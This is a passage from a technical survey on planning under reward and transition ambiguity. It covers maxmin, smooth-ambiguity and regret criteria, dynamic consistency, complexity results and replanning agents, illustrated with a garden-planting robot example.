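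$$-\tfrac12 e^{-\alpha(x_A+y_A)/2} - \tfrac12 e^{-\alpha(x_B+y_B)/2} \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac14\big(e^{-\alpha x_A/2}+e^{-\alpha x_B/2}\big)\big(e^{-\alpha y_A/2}+e^{-\alpha y_B/2}\big).$$

Multiplying out the second expression gives two extra terms, in which Alice wants herbs in one room and flowers in the other. A rectangular hull adds the same combinations for the maxmin agent, with the same effect. The table gives sure equivalents at $\alpha = 1$.

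| How the agent applies φ | Gamble in room 2 | Decline in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To each hypothesis's return over the whole plan | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| To the whole plan, as if Alice's wishes were independent across rooms | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Stage by stage, as in the recursive model | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Within each room, then averaging | −0.05 | 0.24 |

The agent favours the gamble only in the top row, which is also the only row where it is inconsistent. The designer cannot keep both this hedge and a consequentialist agent under any strictly concave $\phi$.

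Inconsistency can also make an agent avoid information. Savochkin and colleagues use Ellsberg's urn with prizes of \$100, $\phi(x) = \ln(1+x)$ and every split of the black and yellow balls equally likely. At first the person values "black or yellow" at 4.21 and "red or yellow" at 4.17. If the person learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions each possible composition on that fact, the values become 3.69 and 3.98, so the preference reverses. A person who foresees this would pay a little not to be told. For the same reason, the greenhouse robot at $\alpha = 1$ would give up as much as 0.12 to settle its choice before learning which room it is in.

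### Attitudes that cannot depend on welfare

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, reach a conclusion similar to the result about exponentials without assuming the smooth model. Their agent's consumption $h_t$ in each period depends on the shocks so far, and the agent discounts the utility $u(h_t)$ by a factor $\gamma$. Its preferences are recursive, meaning that they are dynamically consistent and that its ranking of plans doesn't depend on past consumption or change when all the plans are delayed equally. They are also monotone, meaning that the agent ranks one plan at least as high as another if it yields at least as good a stream in every state of the world.

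They prove that such an agent can be described in two ways. Looking at the whole future, it ranks plans by a sure equivalent $I_0$ of total discounted utility. Working backwards, it uses a sure equivalent $I_{+1}$ of next period's value:

$$V(h) = u(h_0) + \gamma\, I_{+1}\big(V(h^{1})\big),$$

where $h^1$ is the continuation after next period's shock. Both must be translation invariant, so adding a constant $k$ to the utility in every state raises the sure equivalent by exactly $k$. The agent's aversion to ambiguity therefore cannot rise or fall as it becomes better off.

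A designer who uses the recursive smooth model with rewards arriving over time can therefore use exponential functions, but not the square root or the logarithm without giving up monotonicity. A non-monotone robot would sometimes reject a plan whose outcome was at least as good as the alternative's in every state of the world, which is hard to defend to Alice.

The two descriptions must also agree with each other, through an equation that Marinacci and colleagues call generalised rectangularity:

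$$I_0\Big(\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t u(h_t)\Big) = \gamma\, I_{+1}\Big(s \mapsto \tfrac1\gamma\, I_0\Big(\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t u(h^s_t)\Big)\Big).$$

Here $h^s$ is the plan given that the next shock is $s$. The right-hand side evaluates the plan after each possible shock and then combines those values. If both sure equivalents are expectations, the equation is the rule that the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. For maxmin preferences, it reduces to Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity. When the agent learns over time, there is one such equation for every history.

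Given a translation-invariant $I_0$, the agent is dynamically consistent if some $I_{+1}$ solves the equation. In the greenhouse example, with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, room 1 on its own has a sure equivalent of 0.57, and room 2 has −0.43 with the gamble and 0 without it. To match the whole-plan values, $I_{+1}$ would have to turn (0.57, −0.43) into 0.50 and (0.57, 0) into 0.38. Its value would then have to fall when room 2 improves, which no sure equivalent can do. An exponential $\phi$ therefore satisfies the condition on welfare levels but fails the condition linking the stages.

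If the agent also likes to hedge, in the sense that mixing two equally good plans never makes it worse off, Marinacci and colleagues show that only variational preferences remain. An agent with such preferences minimises expected utility plus a cost for each prior, and a maxmin agent is the special case in which every prior costs either nothing or infinity. The exponential smooth agent belongs to this class by a standard identity:

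$$-\frac1\alpha\ln\sum_k\mu_k e^{-\alpha R_k} = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\sum_k \nu_k R_k + \frac1\alpha\sum_k\nu_k\ln\frac{\nu_k}{\mu_k}\Big\}.$$

An agent with smooth ambiguity preferences acts as though an adversary could shift the weights from $\mu$ to $\nu$, subject to a penalty. In the greenhouse at $\alpha=1$, the adversary gives herbs a probability of 27% when the robot evaluates, at the start, a plan to decline, and 88% when the robot evaluates gambling in room 2. The smooth penalty restrains the adversary but still lets it change the weights midway.

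A designer who wants the robot to share human attitudes faces a further conflict. The 2023 version of *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* cites experiments by Baillon and Placido in which constant aversion fits people's choices poorly. The experiments favour models where aversion can fall as people become better off. The paper proposes keeping recursivity and weakening monotonicity, so that a plan is required to rank higher only when it is better in every state and every period.

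The restriction on welfare levels is also weaker when only a final total matters, as when Alice inspects the finished garden. For such problems, the 2023 version shows that recursivity does not restrict ambiguity attitudes in general, using examples in which the agent behaves as if it had a single probability distribution. A robot can behave this way by maximising $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\sum_k\mu_k\,\phi(R_k(\tau))]$, which is consistent for any increasing $\phi$ as long as the robot remembers its accrued return vector. But this is ordinary risk aversion, because the robot treats known chances and uncertainty about hypotheses alike. With a square-root $\phi$, it values a fair coin flip between returns of 10 and 0 at 2.5, and it gives the same value to an option that returns 10 under one of two equally likely hypotheses and 0 under the other.

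## Which policies are optimal and how hard they are to find

The earlier examples in which a cautious plan broke down were small enough to solve by hand. A robot with thousands of states and dozens of reward hypotheses needs an algorithm, and its designer needs to know how much memory the resulting policy requires. When transitions are known and rewards are unobserved, the policy with the best worst case over the whole plan needs no memory, and standard software finds it quickly. Changing the criterion, requiring a deterministic plan or making the transitions uncertain can each make the problem much harder.

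### The whole-plan worst case as a linear program

A policy with occupancy measure $d$ has return $\langle r_k, d\rangle$ under hypothesis $k$. Write $D$ for the set of all non-negative solutions to the flow equations. The agent then solves

$$\max_{d \in D}\ \min_k\ \langle r_k, d\rangle.$$

Grand-Clément proves that stationary policies can do as well as any others. Every policy shares its occupancy measure with some stationary policy, so the two have the same worst-case expected return. The argument applies to any criterion that depends only on a policy's expected returns, including the smooth criterion.

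For a list of $K$ hypotheses, the problem is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{d,\,t}\quad & t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) && \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K,\\
& d \in D.
\end{aligned}$$

The variable $t$ is the guarantee. Solving a linear program takes time polynomial in its size, and this one has only $K$ more constraints and one more variable than the program for a single known reward function. The agent then converts the solution $d$ into a stationary policy.

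In the two-room greenhouse, where $q$ is the probability of gambling in room 2, the program maximises $t$ subject to $t \le 1 - q/2$ and $t \le q/2$. The solution is $q = 1$, the plan the robot abandons on arrival.

The policy may need to randomise, but not often. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of positive variables cannot exceed the number of constraints that bind them. So some optimal policy uses at most $K-1$ more state-action pairs than the number of states it visits. With two hypotheses, it randomises between two actions in at most one state. For the beds of 5, 3 and 3 square metres, the robot can plant herbs in the largest bed and flowers in the second, then plant herbs in the third with probability 1/6 and flowers otherwise. This guarantees 5.5, the same as tossing a coin at every bed.

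The program can also return a dominated policy. For example, two policies with returns (1, 1) and (1, 2) both guarantee 1, so the program can return the first even though the second dominates it. Grand-Clément shows that at least one optimal policy is not dominated, and that the agent can find one by solving a second linear program that maximises the sum of the returns among the policies with the best guarantee.

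### Infinite sets and the least favourable prior

The set of possible reward functions need not be a finite list. Suppose it is a polytope, the set of all $r$ that satisfy a system of linear inequalities $Cr \ge c$. It may have too many corners to list, but linear programming duality replaces the adversary's minimum with a maximum:

$$\min_{r:\,Cr \ge c} \langle r, d\rangle = \max_{y \ge 0,\ C^{\top}y = d} c^{\top} y.$$

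The agent can then choose $d$ and $y$ together in a single linear program.

Gadot and colleagues study sets in which the true reward function lies within a distance $\alpha$ of a written one, $r_0$. They measure distance over all state-action pairs at once with an $L_p$ norm, so a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. The worst-case return is

$$\langle r_0, d\rangle - \alpha\, \lVert d \rVert_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

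For $p = 2$, the penalty is lower when the agent spreads its visits more evenly. For example, in a one-period choice between written rewards of 1 and 0.9 with $\alpha = 0.5$, taking the better action guarantees 0.5, while choosing at even odds guarantees about 0.6. For $p = \infty$, the set is a rectangular box and the penalty is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the agent follows the policy that is best for the written rewards, as it would without uncertainty. The objective is concave in every case, so the problem remains tractable.

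The order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter, provided that the adversary can mix hypotheses:

$$\max_{d \in D}\ \min_k\ \langle r_k, d\rangle = \min_{\nu}\ \max_{d \in D}\ \Big\langle \sum_k \nu_k r_k,\ d \Big\rangle.$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over probability distributions on the hypotheses. The minimum on the right-hand side is reached at a least favourable prior, meaning one under which an averaging agent would do worst. Every maxmin policy is optimal for an averaging agent with that prior. In the lava problem, if lava is harmful with probability $w$, the direct route averages $10 - 16w$ and the detour yields 4, so any $w$ of at least 3/8 is least favourable. The maxmin robot takes the detour as if it held such a prior, even though its actual probability for harmful lava was only 1/4.

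A policy that is optimal under the least favourable prior need not be a maxmin policy. Grand-Clément's one-state example has two actions and two reward functions, and each action is rewarded under only one of the functions, a different one for each action. The least favourable prior gives each reward function probability ½. Both actions then have an expected reward of ½, so every policy is optimal under that prior, but only choosing each action with probability ½ achieves the maxmin guarantee. To stick to a plan using the weights $\nu$, an agent therefore also needs the plan's action probabilities.

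The smooth criterion leads to a similar problem over the same set:

$$\max_{d \in D}\ \sum_k \mu_k\, \phi\big(\langle r_k, d\rangle\big).$$

Each term is a concave function of a linear one, so the sum is concave, and standard convex optimisation finds the maximum to any desired accuracy. If every hypothesis has positive probability, the solution is never wasteful, because $\phi$ is increasing and so a higher return under any hypothesis raises the total.

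### When the agent needs memory

The argument for stationary policies fails for the path-level worst case, which depends on how rewards combine within a run. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the robot first plants two square metres of herbs, worth (2, 0), or of flowers, worth (0, 2). It then reaches a state where one bed of two square metres remains, which it can plant with herbs or flowers. The state records only that one bed is left.

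| Rule for the last bed | Whole-plan value | Path-level value |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 2 | 1 |
| Plant whatever the first bed lacks | 2 | 2 |

Without memory, the robot plants the same thing twice in half of its runs, and those runs return 0 in the worst case. Its expected return is still 2 under either hypothesis, so memory doesn't improve the result under the whole-plan criterion.

The original state lacks the accrued return vector. Adding it makes the path-level problem an ordinary decision process, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

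Tracking these vectors makes the state space larger. If a run has $T$ steps and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, there are at most $(TM+1)^K$ possible vectors. Adding the same amount to every component raises the minimum by that amount and leaves the best action unchanged, so the agent needs to store only the $K-1$ differences between components. With two hypotheses, 100 steps and rewards of up to 10, each state has at most 2,001 possible differences, but with twenty hypotheses the table would be too large to store.

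Discounted rewards are rarely whole numbers, but the agent can round each one to the nearest multiple of a small $\delta$. Rounding changes the worst-case total of a trajectory by at most $T\delta/2$, so when there are only a few hypotheses, a moderately small $\delta$ is accurate enough.

Memory can also help under the whole-plan criterion if the agent observes its rewards. In the one-state example, even odds guarantee 5 at a discount factor of 0.9, the most that is possible without observation. An agent that sees its rewards can choose at random once and look at the result. If it receives 1, it repeats the action forever, and if it receives 0, it switches. Its expected return is

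$$\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 9.5$$

under either reward function.

This advantage depends on the hypothesis set being non-convex. If the mixtures of the two reward functions are added, the set includes one in which both actions always give a reward of ½. Every policy earns 5 under that reward function, whatever it observes, so no policy can guarantee more. Grand-Clément proves that for any compact, convex set of reward functions, no policy can guarantee more than the best stationary policy. By duality, the set contains a reward function under which even the best policy earns no more than the stationary guarantee, and observing rewards cannot help an agent beat the best policy for a known reward function.

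Adding mixtures to the list is therefore harmless while rewards are hidden, but once the agent can observe rewards, it may lose the value of learning. Leaving mixtures out can also be a mistake. A robot that treated the finite sample of weights from inverse reward design as complete could often narrow it to a single hypothesis after observing one reward, even though the true weights probably lie between the sampled ones.

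### Uncertain transitions and learning

Uncertain transitions undermine the occupancy argument. The flow equations contain the transition probabilities, so a policy's occupancy measure depends on the hypothesis. A stationary policy that matches another policy's occupancy measure under one hypothesis may therefore not match it under a different one.

The agent can also learn about transitions as it acts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state, worth 1, and the other to a bad state, worth 0. The agent returns to the start after each attempt and doesn't know in advance which action is which. The best stationary policy chooses between them at even odds every time, which guarantees a return of about 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent instead randomizes only on the first attempt, then repeats that action if it led to the good state and switches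 otherwise, it guarantees about 4.29. Since discounting makes distant rewards negligible, an agent that wants only a nearly optimal return can stop using its memory after enough periods.

Here too, adding all mixtures of the two hypotheses removes the advantage. But when transitions are coupled across states, an optimal policy may depend on the past in complicated ways. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, connect this dependence to learning. Their agent maximises its long-run average reward per period, and nature fixes the transition probabilities before the agent starts.

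A policy's regret is the total reward it forgoes compared with an agent that knew the transitions. If a learning policy's regret grows more slowly than time under every hypothesis, its average reward approaches the best possible average under each one. Its worst-case long-run average is therefore the lowest of these best averages, and no policy can guarantee more. Wang and Si show that such policies exist under a condition that, roughly, rules out early mistakes that trap the agent permanently. They also construct a problem that violates this condition, in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time.

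A learning policy can be optimal in the long run and still lose heavily early on, because it keeps exploring. Wang and Si therefore design a policy that follows the best plan for the worst-case model while testing whether the data fit that model. If they do not, the policy switches to learning. The policy's shortfall relative to the guaranteed average stays bounded however long it runs.

None of this helps an agent that is uncertain about its rewards and cannot observe them. In the one-state example, any policy's average rewards under the two reward functions sum to 1 per period, while the best possible average under each is 1. Every policy therefore continues indefinitely to fall short of the best average by at least half a unit per period under one of the two functions.

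### Why deterministic plans are harder

A designer may insist on a deterministic plan because it is easier to explain or to get approved. This requirement rules out the mixtures the linear program relies on and makes the problem NP-hard. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for all problems whose solutions are quick to check, and researchers widely regard NP-hard problems as intractable in the worst case.

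The beds show the difficulty. Suppose there are $n$ beds with whole-number areas $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and a total area of $W$. The robot visits them in turn and plants herbs or flowers in each. A deterministic plan that gives herbs an area of $x$ guarantees $\min(x,\, W-x)$, which equals $W/2$ only if herbs and flowers get equal areas. Asking whether some deterministic plan guarantees $W/2$ is therefore the same as asking whether the areas split into two groups with equal sums. This is the number-partition problem, which is NP-hard. (With discounting, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{-t}$ produces the same totals.)

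The path-level criterion is just as hard, even for an agent that may randomise and remember everything. Its value is an average over trajectories, so it can reach $W/2$ only if some single trajectory does. Deterministic planning with a smooth criterion is hard for the same reason, since $\phi(x)+\phi(W-x)$ is largest at an equal split if the hypotheses are equally likely and $\phi$ is strictly concave. By contrast, an agent that uses the whole-plan criterion and may randomise can guarantee $W/2$ by tossing a fair coin at each bed, without having to find an equal split.

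Two hypotheses are enough for these results, but the hardness is mild. The robot can go through the beds one at a time and list every total area that the herbs planted so far could cover. For beds with areas of 5, 3 and 3, the final list is 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 11, and the best guarantee is 5. The list never has more than $W+1$ entries, so the method is slow only if the areas are enormous numbers. Computer scientists call such problems weakly NP-hard.

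The loss from giving up randomisation is also small here. The best randomised plan needs a random choice for only one bed, and replacing it with the better fixed choice loses at most half that bed's area.

With many reward hypotheses, the problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. This can be shown by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". Each variable gets a step at which the agent sets it to true or false, and each clause gets a reward hypothesis under which the agent earns 1 for each of the clause's three conditions that it meets. A deterministic plan guarantees at least 1 if it satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise.

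Even a rough approximation of the best deterministic guarantee would therefore be enough to determine whether all the clauses can be satisfied together. The path-level value has the same gap, even if the agent randomises. It is at least 1 if all the clauses can be satisfied together and 0 otherwise. Under the whole-plan criterion, tossing a fair coin for every variable guarantees an expected return of 1.5 in either case.

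Operations researchers study the same contrast in shortest-path problems, where a traveller picks a route without knowing which of several cost scenarios holds. A deterministic plan in a deterministic world is a route, so both constructions become route problems if two parallel roads join each pair of neighbouring junctions. These problems are weakly hard for two scenarios and strongly hard when the number of scenarios can grow.

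When transitions are random, the table of accrued returns still works under the path-level criterion, because the enlarged problem is an ordinary decision process. The table doesn't work for deterministic plans under the whole-plan criterion, where the best action in one branch depends on what the agent plans to do in the others.

### Coupled transitions

With uncertain rewards, evaluating a fixed policy means computing $K$ returns and taking the smallest. Policy evaluation can be NP-hard when transitions are coupled. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a route through a graph that visits every node once and returns to the start.

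In the proof, $n$ towns are joined by one-way roads. The agent starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there. It has no decisions to make. An adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads leaving each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of the roads entering it. The second constraint couples the probabilities across towns and implies that the agent takes at most $n$ steps on average to return home. Its total discounted reward is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can reach this bound only if every trip home takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if the map has a tour of all the towns.

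Some coupled sets may be easier. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a standard hardness proof encodes a difficult integer program in a set with many linear constraints. A norm ball around known transition probabilities lacks this structure for $p > 1$. For $p = 1$ it has one simple constraint, and the resulting integer program is easy. This removes one obstacle but does not prove that all norm balls are tractable, although Wang and Si credit Kumar and colleagues with polynomial-time evaluation for $p = 1$.

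With only a short list of transition hypotheses, the agent can easily evaluate a fixed policy, but finding the best policy is still hard. Grand-Clément reports that, with two hypotheses, both the maxmin problem and maximising the plain average of the returns are NP-hard. The averaging agent is dynamically consistent, but its optimal policy may still need memory and be hard to compute.

Planning can be hard when rewards and transitions are both uncertain, even if the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular. Grand-Clément's proof, which he credits ChatGPT with finding, uses a network of people, some of whom know each other. The agent moves from its starting state to a person drawn from a distribution $x$ that the adversary chooses. Its reward for reaching a person is minus the probability that a second draw from $x$ would be someone that person knows. The expected reward is therefore minus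 the probability that two people drawn independently from $x$ know each other.

The adversary chooses $x$ to maximize this probability. If it spreads $x$ evenly over a clique, a group of $m$ people who all know each other, the two people drawn know each other unless they are the same person, so the probability is $1 - 1/m$. Motzkin and Straus proved that spreading $x$ evenly over a largest clique is optimal. The worst-case return therefore determines the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find.

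The difficulty in this construction comes from multiplying uncertain probabilities by uncertain rewards that depend on the next state. Coupling across states does not contribute, because only the starting state has uncertain probabilities and rewards. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, Grand-Clément shows that the problem remains tractable for convex, s-rectangular uncertainty sets.

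### Minimax regret

Minimax regret looks like a small variation on the worst case, and for a finite list of reward hypotheses it is one. The agent first solves an ordinary planning problem for each hypothesis to find the best possible return $V^*_k$. It then minimises $t$ subject to

$$V^*_k - \langle r_k, d\rangle \le t \qquad \text{for every } k,$$

which is again a linear program over $D$ with a stationary solution.

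The two criteria differ in how hard they are to optimise when the possible reward functions form a polytope. For the worst case, the adversary minimises a linear function of $r$. For regret, it maximises $V^*(r) - \langle r, d\rangle$, which is convex in $r$ and may have local maxima at a huge number of the polytope's corners. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising maximum regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard.

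An example shows why. An agent makes $n$ decisions in a row, and at decision $i$ it chooses between a reward of $y_i$ and a reward of $-y_i$. It knows only that each $y_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and that $\sum_i w_i y_i = 0$ for given whole numbers $w_i$. A policy that maximizes the worst-case expected total reward is easy to find. Choosing each option with probability 1/2 guarantees 0, and no policy can guarantee more, since every $y_i$ might be zero.

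An agent that knew the rewards would earn $\sum_i |y_i|$, so playing even odds has a regret of $\sum_i |y_i|$. No policy has a lower maximum regret, because a policy loses under $-y$ whatever it earns under $y$, so it earns at most 0 under one of the two. The minimax regret is therefore the largest possible value of $\sum_i |y_i|$. It equals $n$ only if all the $y_i$ can be 1 or −1 at the same time, that is, only if the numbers $w_i$ split into two groups with equal sums.

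Designers nevertheless like regret because it tends to produce less conservative policies than the worst-case criterion does. In their work on reward elicitation, Regan and Boutilier use it to decide which questions to ask a user about the rewards.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who prepares $k$ deterministic, memoryless policies in advance and picks one after learning which model is true. For example, a rescue team might train for a few plans and choose one after inspecting the disaster area. The paper proves that finding the best set is NP-hard even for $k = 1$, by building models in which some policy has zero regret exactly when a given 3-SAT formula can be satisfied.

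Their models can differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. If only the rewards differ, a zero-regret question of this kind is easy. A policy with zero regret under every hypothesis must maximise the sum of the reward functions, and its total must equal $\sum_k V^*_k$. The agent can check whether the maximum reaches this total by solving a few ordinary planning problems. Deciding whether a policy can achieve other regret levels remains hard even when only the rewards differ. In the clause construction above, the best return under each hypothesis is 3, so a deterministic plan has a maximum regret of at most 2 exactly when it satisfies every clause.

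In experiments by Lutz and colleagues, preparing a second policy always reduced regret the most, often to near zero. For example, if Alice will say what she wants in the beds just before the robot starts, the robot needs only two plans, all herbs and all flowers, and has no reason to hedge.

The table compares the main versions of the problem. The last column is for an agent that replans from its current state with the same criterion. Except where noted, the transitions are known, the rewards are hidden, and the agent has a finite list of reward hypotheses.

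| Criterion | Policy needed | Complexity | Keeps its plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over hypotheses | Stationary, deterministic | Ordinary planning | Yes |
| Whole-plan worst case | Stationary, may randomise | Linear program | Not in general |
| Whole-plan worst case, deterministic plans only | Deterministic by requirement | NP-hard with two hypotheses, strongly so with many | Not in general |
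| Smooth ambiguity, whole plan | Stationary, may randomise | Concave program | Not in general |
| Path-level worst case | Deterministic, with the accrued return vector | Weakly NP-hard with few hypotheses, strongly with many | Yes, if it keeps the vector |
| Step-level worst case | Stationary, deterministic | Ordinary planning | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Stationary, may randomise | Linear program | Not in general |
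| Minimax regret, polytope of rewards | Stationary, may randomise | NP-hard | Not in general |
| Worst case over coupled transitions | May depend on the whole history | NP-hard, sometimes even to evaluate | Not in general |
| Average over transition hypotheses | May depend on the whole history | NP-hard with two hypotheses | Yes, if it updates by Bayes' rule |

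## What a replanning agent can do

Many agents recompute their plan at every step to keep small errors in their world model from accumulating. Whether a replanning maxmin agent keeps its guarantee depends on what it carries over from one calculation to the next. The table applies four rules to the two plans that broke down earlier, gambling in room 2 of the greenhouse and planting flowers after herbs. Each figure is the lower of the expected returns under the two hypotheses, counted from the start.

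| Agent | What it does at each step | Two rooms | After herbs, flowers or lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Makes a new best plan from here and takes its first step | 0 | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow | 0 | 1 |
| Remembering | Makes a new plan, counting the rewards it has already collected | 0 | 2 |
| Committed | Follows the plan it made at the start | ½ | 2 |

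### Naive and committed agents

A naive agent assumes that it will carry out the rest of today's plan, and this can make it lose more than the hedge. Suppose that before the coin flip, the robot can skip the greenhouse and plant a quarter of a square metre of lavender outside, for a guaranteed ¼. The naive robot compares this ¼ with the ½ that its plan guarantees, enters the greenhouse, and then declines the gamble. It ends up with a guarantee of 0, less than the ¼ it would have had by planting outside.

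A committed agent solves the problem once, stores the policy and keeps the full guarantee in both examples. However, the guarantee covers only the problem the agent solved. If room 2 contains something missing from the model, the stored policy has no instruction for it.

### Predicting later choices

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proposed a middle course for people whose tastes change over time. His consistent planner chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) extends the idea to ambiguity-averse agents.

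The planner works backwards. At each final decision point it finds the option that it will prefer once it gets there, and deletes the others. It then moves back one step, compares the surviving plans by the preferences it will have at that step, and repeats. For a maxmin agent with reward hypotheses, let $V_k(s')$ be the return under hypothesis $k$ of whatever the agent will do from state $s'$ onwards. In state $s$ it will choose

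$$a(s) \in \arg\max_a\ \min_k \Big[\, r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big],$$

and it then records the return of that choice under every hypothesis. The robust Bellman equation passes a single worst-case number back from each state. This calculation passes back $K$ numbers, so the agent knows exactly what its future behaviour is worth under each hypothesis.

In the greenhouse, the robot foresees that it will decline in room 2. That leaves only one plan, with a guarantee of 0, so foresight doesn't help unless the robot has an earlier decision it can adjust. If it can choose beforehand to plant lavender outside, the sophisticated robot does so and gets a certain ¼.

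Siniscalchi's main example has the same structure. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. One ball is drawn. A person can take a safe bet, which pays ½ on amber or blue and 1 on green, or wait to hear whether the ball is green. If it is, they get 1, and if not, they bet on amber or blue for a prize of 1. The guaranteed expected payoff is 2/3 from waiting and then betting on blue, ½ from the safe bet, and 1/3 from waiting and then betting on amber. But on hearing that the ball is not green, the person prefers to bet on amber. Someone who can commit to blue in advance is therefore guaranteed 2/3. A sophisticated person foresees the switch to amber and takes the safe bet, which guarantees ½. A naive person waits, planning to bet on blue, then switches to amber and is guaranteed only 1/3.

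Sophistication can also produce odd behaviour. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, a person bets on one of two outcomes and may first look at a signal. With the example's error parameter set to 0.05, the signal is right 90% of the time under every prior in the person's set, but the priors differ completely on which outcome is likely. Committing to follow the signal wins with probability 0.9, while ignoring it guarantees only a 0.05 chance of winning. But after the signal points to the first outcome, one of the priors implies that the signal must be wrong, and the person prefers to bet against it. A sophisticated person foresees this and looks anyway, because always betting against the signal wins with probability 0.1, which is still better than 0.05.

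In that example, information has positive value, though far less than it would have with commitment. In other examples, its value is negative. The sophisticated greenhouse robot, for instance, would give up anything less than ½ to fix its choice before it learns which room it is in, or to have its option to decline disabled.

Siniscalchi uses this demand for fewer options to define sophistication. Earlier writers described the consistent planner as a series of selves playing a game, which leaves it unclear whose welfare counts. Siniscalchi's planner is a single agent that ranks whole decision trees at the start. It is sophisticated if it is indifferent to deleting options it will later reject. The greenhouse robot values "room 2 with both options" the same as "room 2, decline only", and values "room 2, gamble only" more highly.

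In games, consistent planning may be hard to avoid. Aryal and Stauber extend their two-player example to three players and show that, if two players have the same beliefs about the third and treat their opponents as independent, no choice of rectangular beliefs makes everyone dynamically consistent in every game. They conclude that an analyst must then assume consistent planning, allow players' beliefs to disagree, or study a narrower class of games.

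### Ties and equilibria

Working backwards gives a definite answer only if the agent is never indifferent. Take the beds of 5, 3 and 3 square metres and a robot without a coin. At the last bed, herbs and flowers both guarantee 0 from there on, so either choice is consistent with its preferences. What the robot predicts about this tie determines the whole plan:

- If the robot will fill the last bed with whatever the second bed lacks, it will plant one small bed of each, and the overall guarantee is 3.
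- If the last bed will copy the second, the two small beds together guarantee 0 whichever plant the robot picks. It is then indifferent at the second bed too, and may as well use flowers after herbs. The guarantee is 5.
- If the last bed will copy the second and the second will copy the first, everything gets the same plant, and the guarantee is 0.

The robot never expects to gain by departing from its predicted behaviour in any of these. Strotz's rule selects the first because it breaks ties using the preferences the agent had one step earlier. At the second bed, the robot wants one of each.

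Siniscalchi shows that a simpler rule would undo the theory. Under that rule, an agent that will be indifferent between two options later must also be indifferent between them now. Almost any continuation is exactly as good, on arrival, as some sure amount, so the agent could replace every continuation by its sure amount and work backwards with single numbers. This would make the agent fully consistent and rule out Ellsberg's choices. In room 2, the gamble is as good on arrival as a certain −1. Substituting −1 for the gamble in the original plan lowers the plan's guarantee from ½ to −½, which is its value on the rectangular hull.

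Dominance can settle some ties between policies with the same guarantee. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with uncertain transitions and s-rectangular uncertainty sets. In one example, the first action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. Every policy guarantees only 0, because $\xi$ might be 0, but the second action is better for every other value. The paper selects, among the policies with the best guarantee, one that no other policy dominates, and shows how to compute it with little extra work. Dominance doesn't help with the last bed, because herbs are better under one hypothesis and flowers under the other.

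Without a final step, the agent cannot plan by working backwards. It must instead look for a policy that is a best response to itself, meaning that if it will follow the policy from tomorrow on, it also wants to follow it today. In Grand-Clément's one-state example, with two actions that each earn 1 under a different hypothesis, neither fixed action meets this condition. An agent that will always play action 1 from tomorrow on will earn nothing from then on under the second hypothesis, so it prefers to play action 2 today. The only policy that is a best response to itself is to play each action with probability 1/2.

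### Carrying the rest of the plan along

A more direct remedy, suggested by the formula for a broken plan, is for the agent to rank continuations by $\min_k [\,pV_k + b_k\,]$ after reaching a history that had probability $p$. The term $b_k$, which a consequentialist drops, contains past rewards and the value of branches not taken.

An agent that remembers its accrued return vector restores the part of $b_k$ that comes from the past. This lets it keep its plan in the lavender problem and with the three beds. Remembering the vector doesn't help in room 2, because the agent arrives there with an accrued return of (0, 0).

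Restoring only the past can even make matters worse. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the first bed gets two square metres of herbs or of flowers. The robot can then add one square metre of either plant, or 0.8 of lavender. Lavender is best for the whole plan, because the first bed is worth 1 on average under either hypothesis and lavender brings the total to 1.8 under both. A forgetful robot also plants lavender, because it is the only option with a guarantee above ½. But a robot that remembers planting herbs plants flowers, because one square metre of flowers would bring its total to (2, 1), against (2.8, 0.8) with lavender. Likewise, it plants herbs after flowers. Its guarantee from the start is only 1.5, because it gives up value to correct an imbalance that already evens out across the two outcomes of the coin toss.

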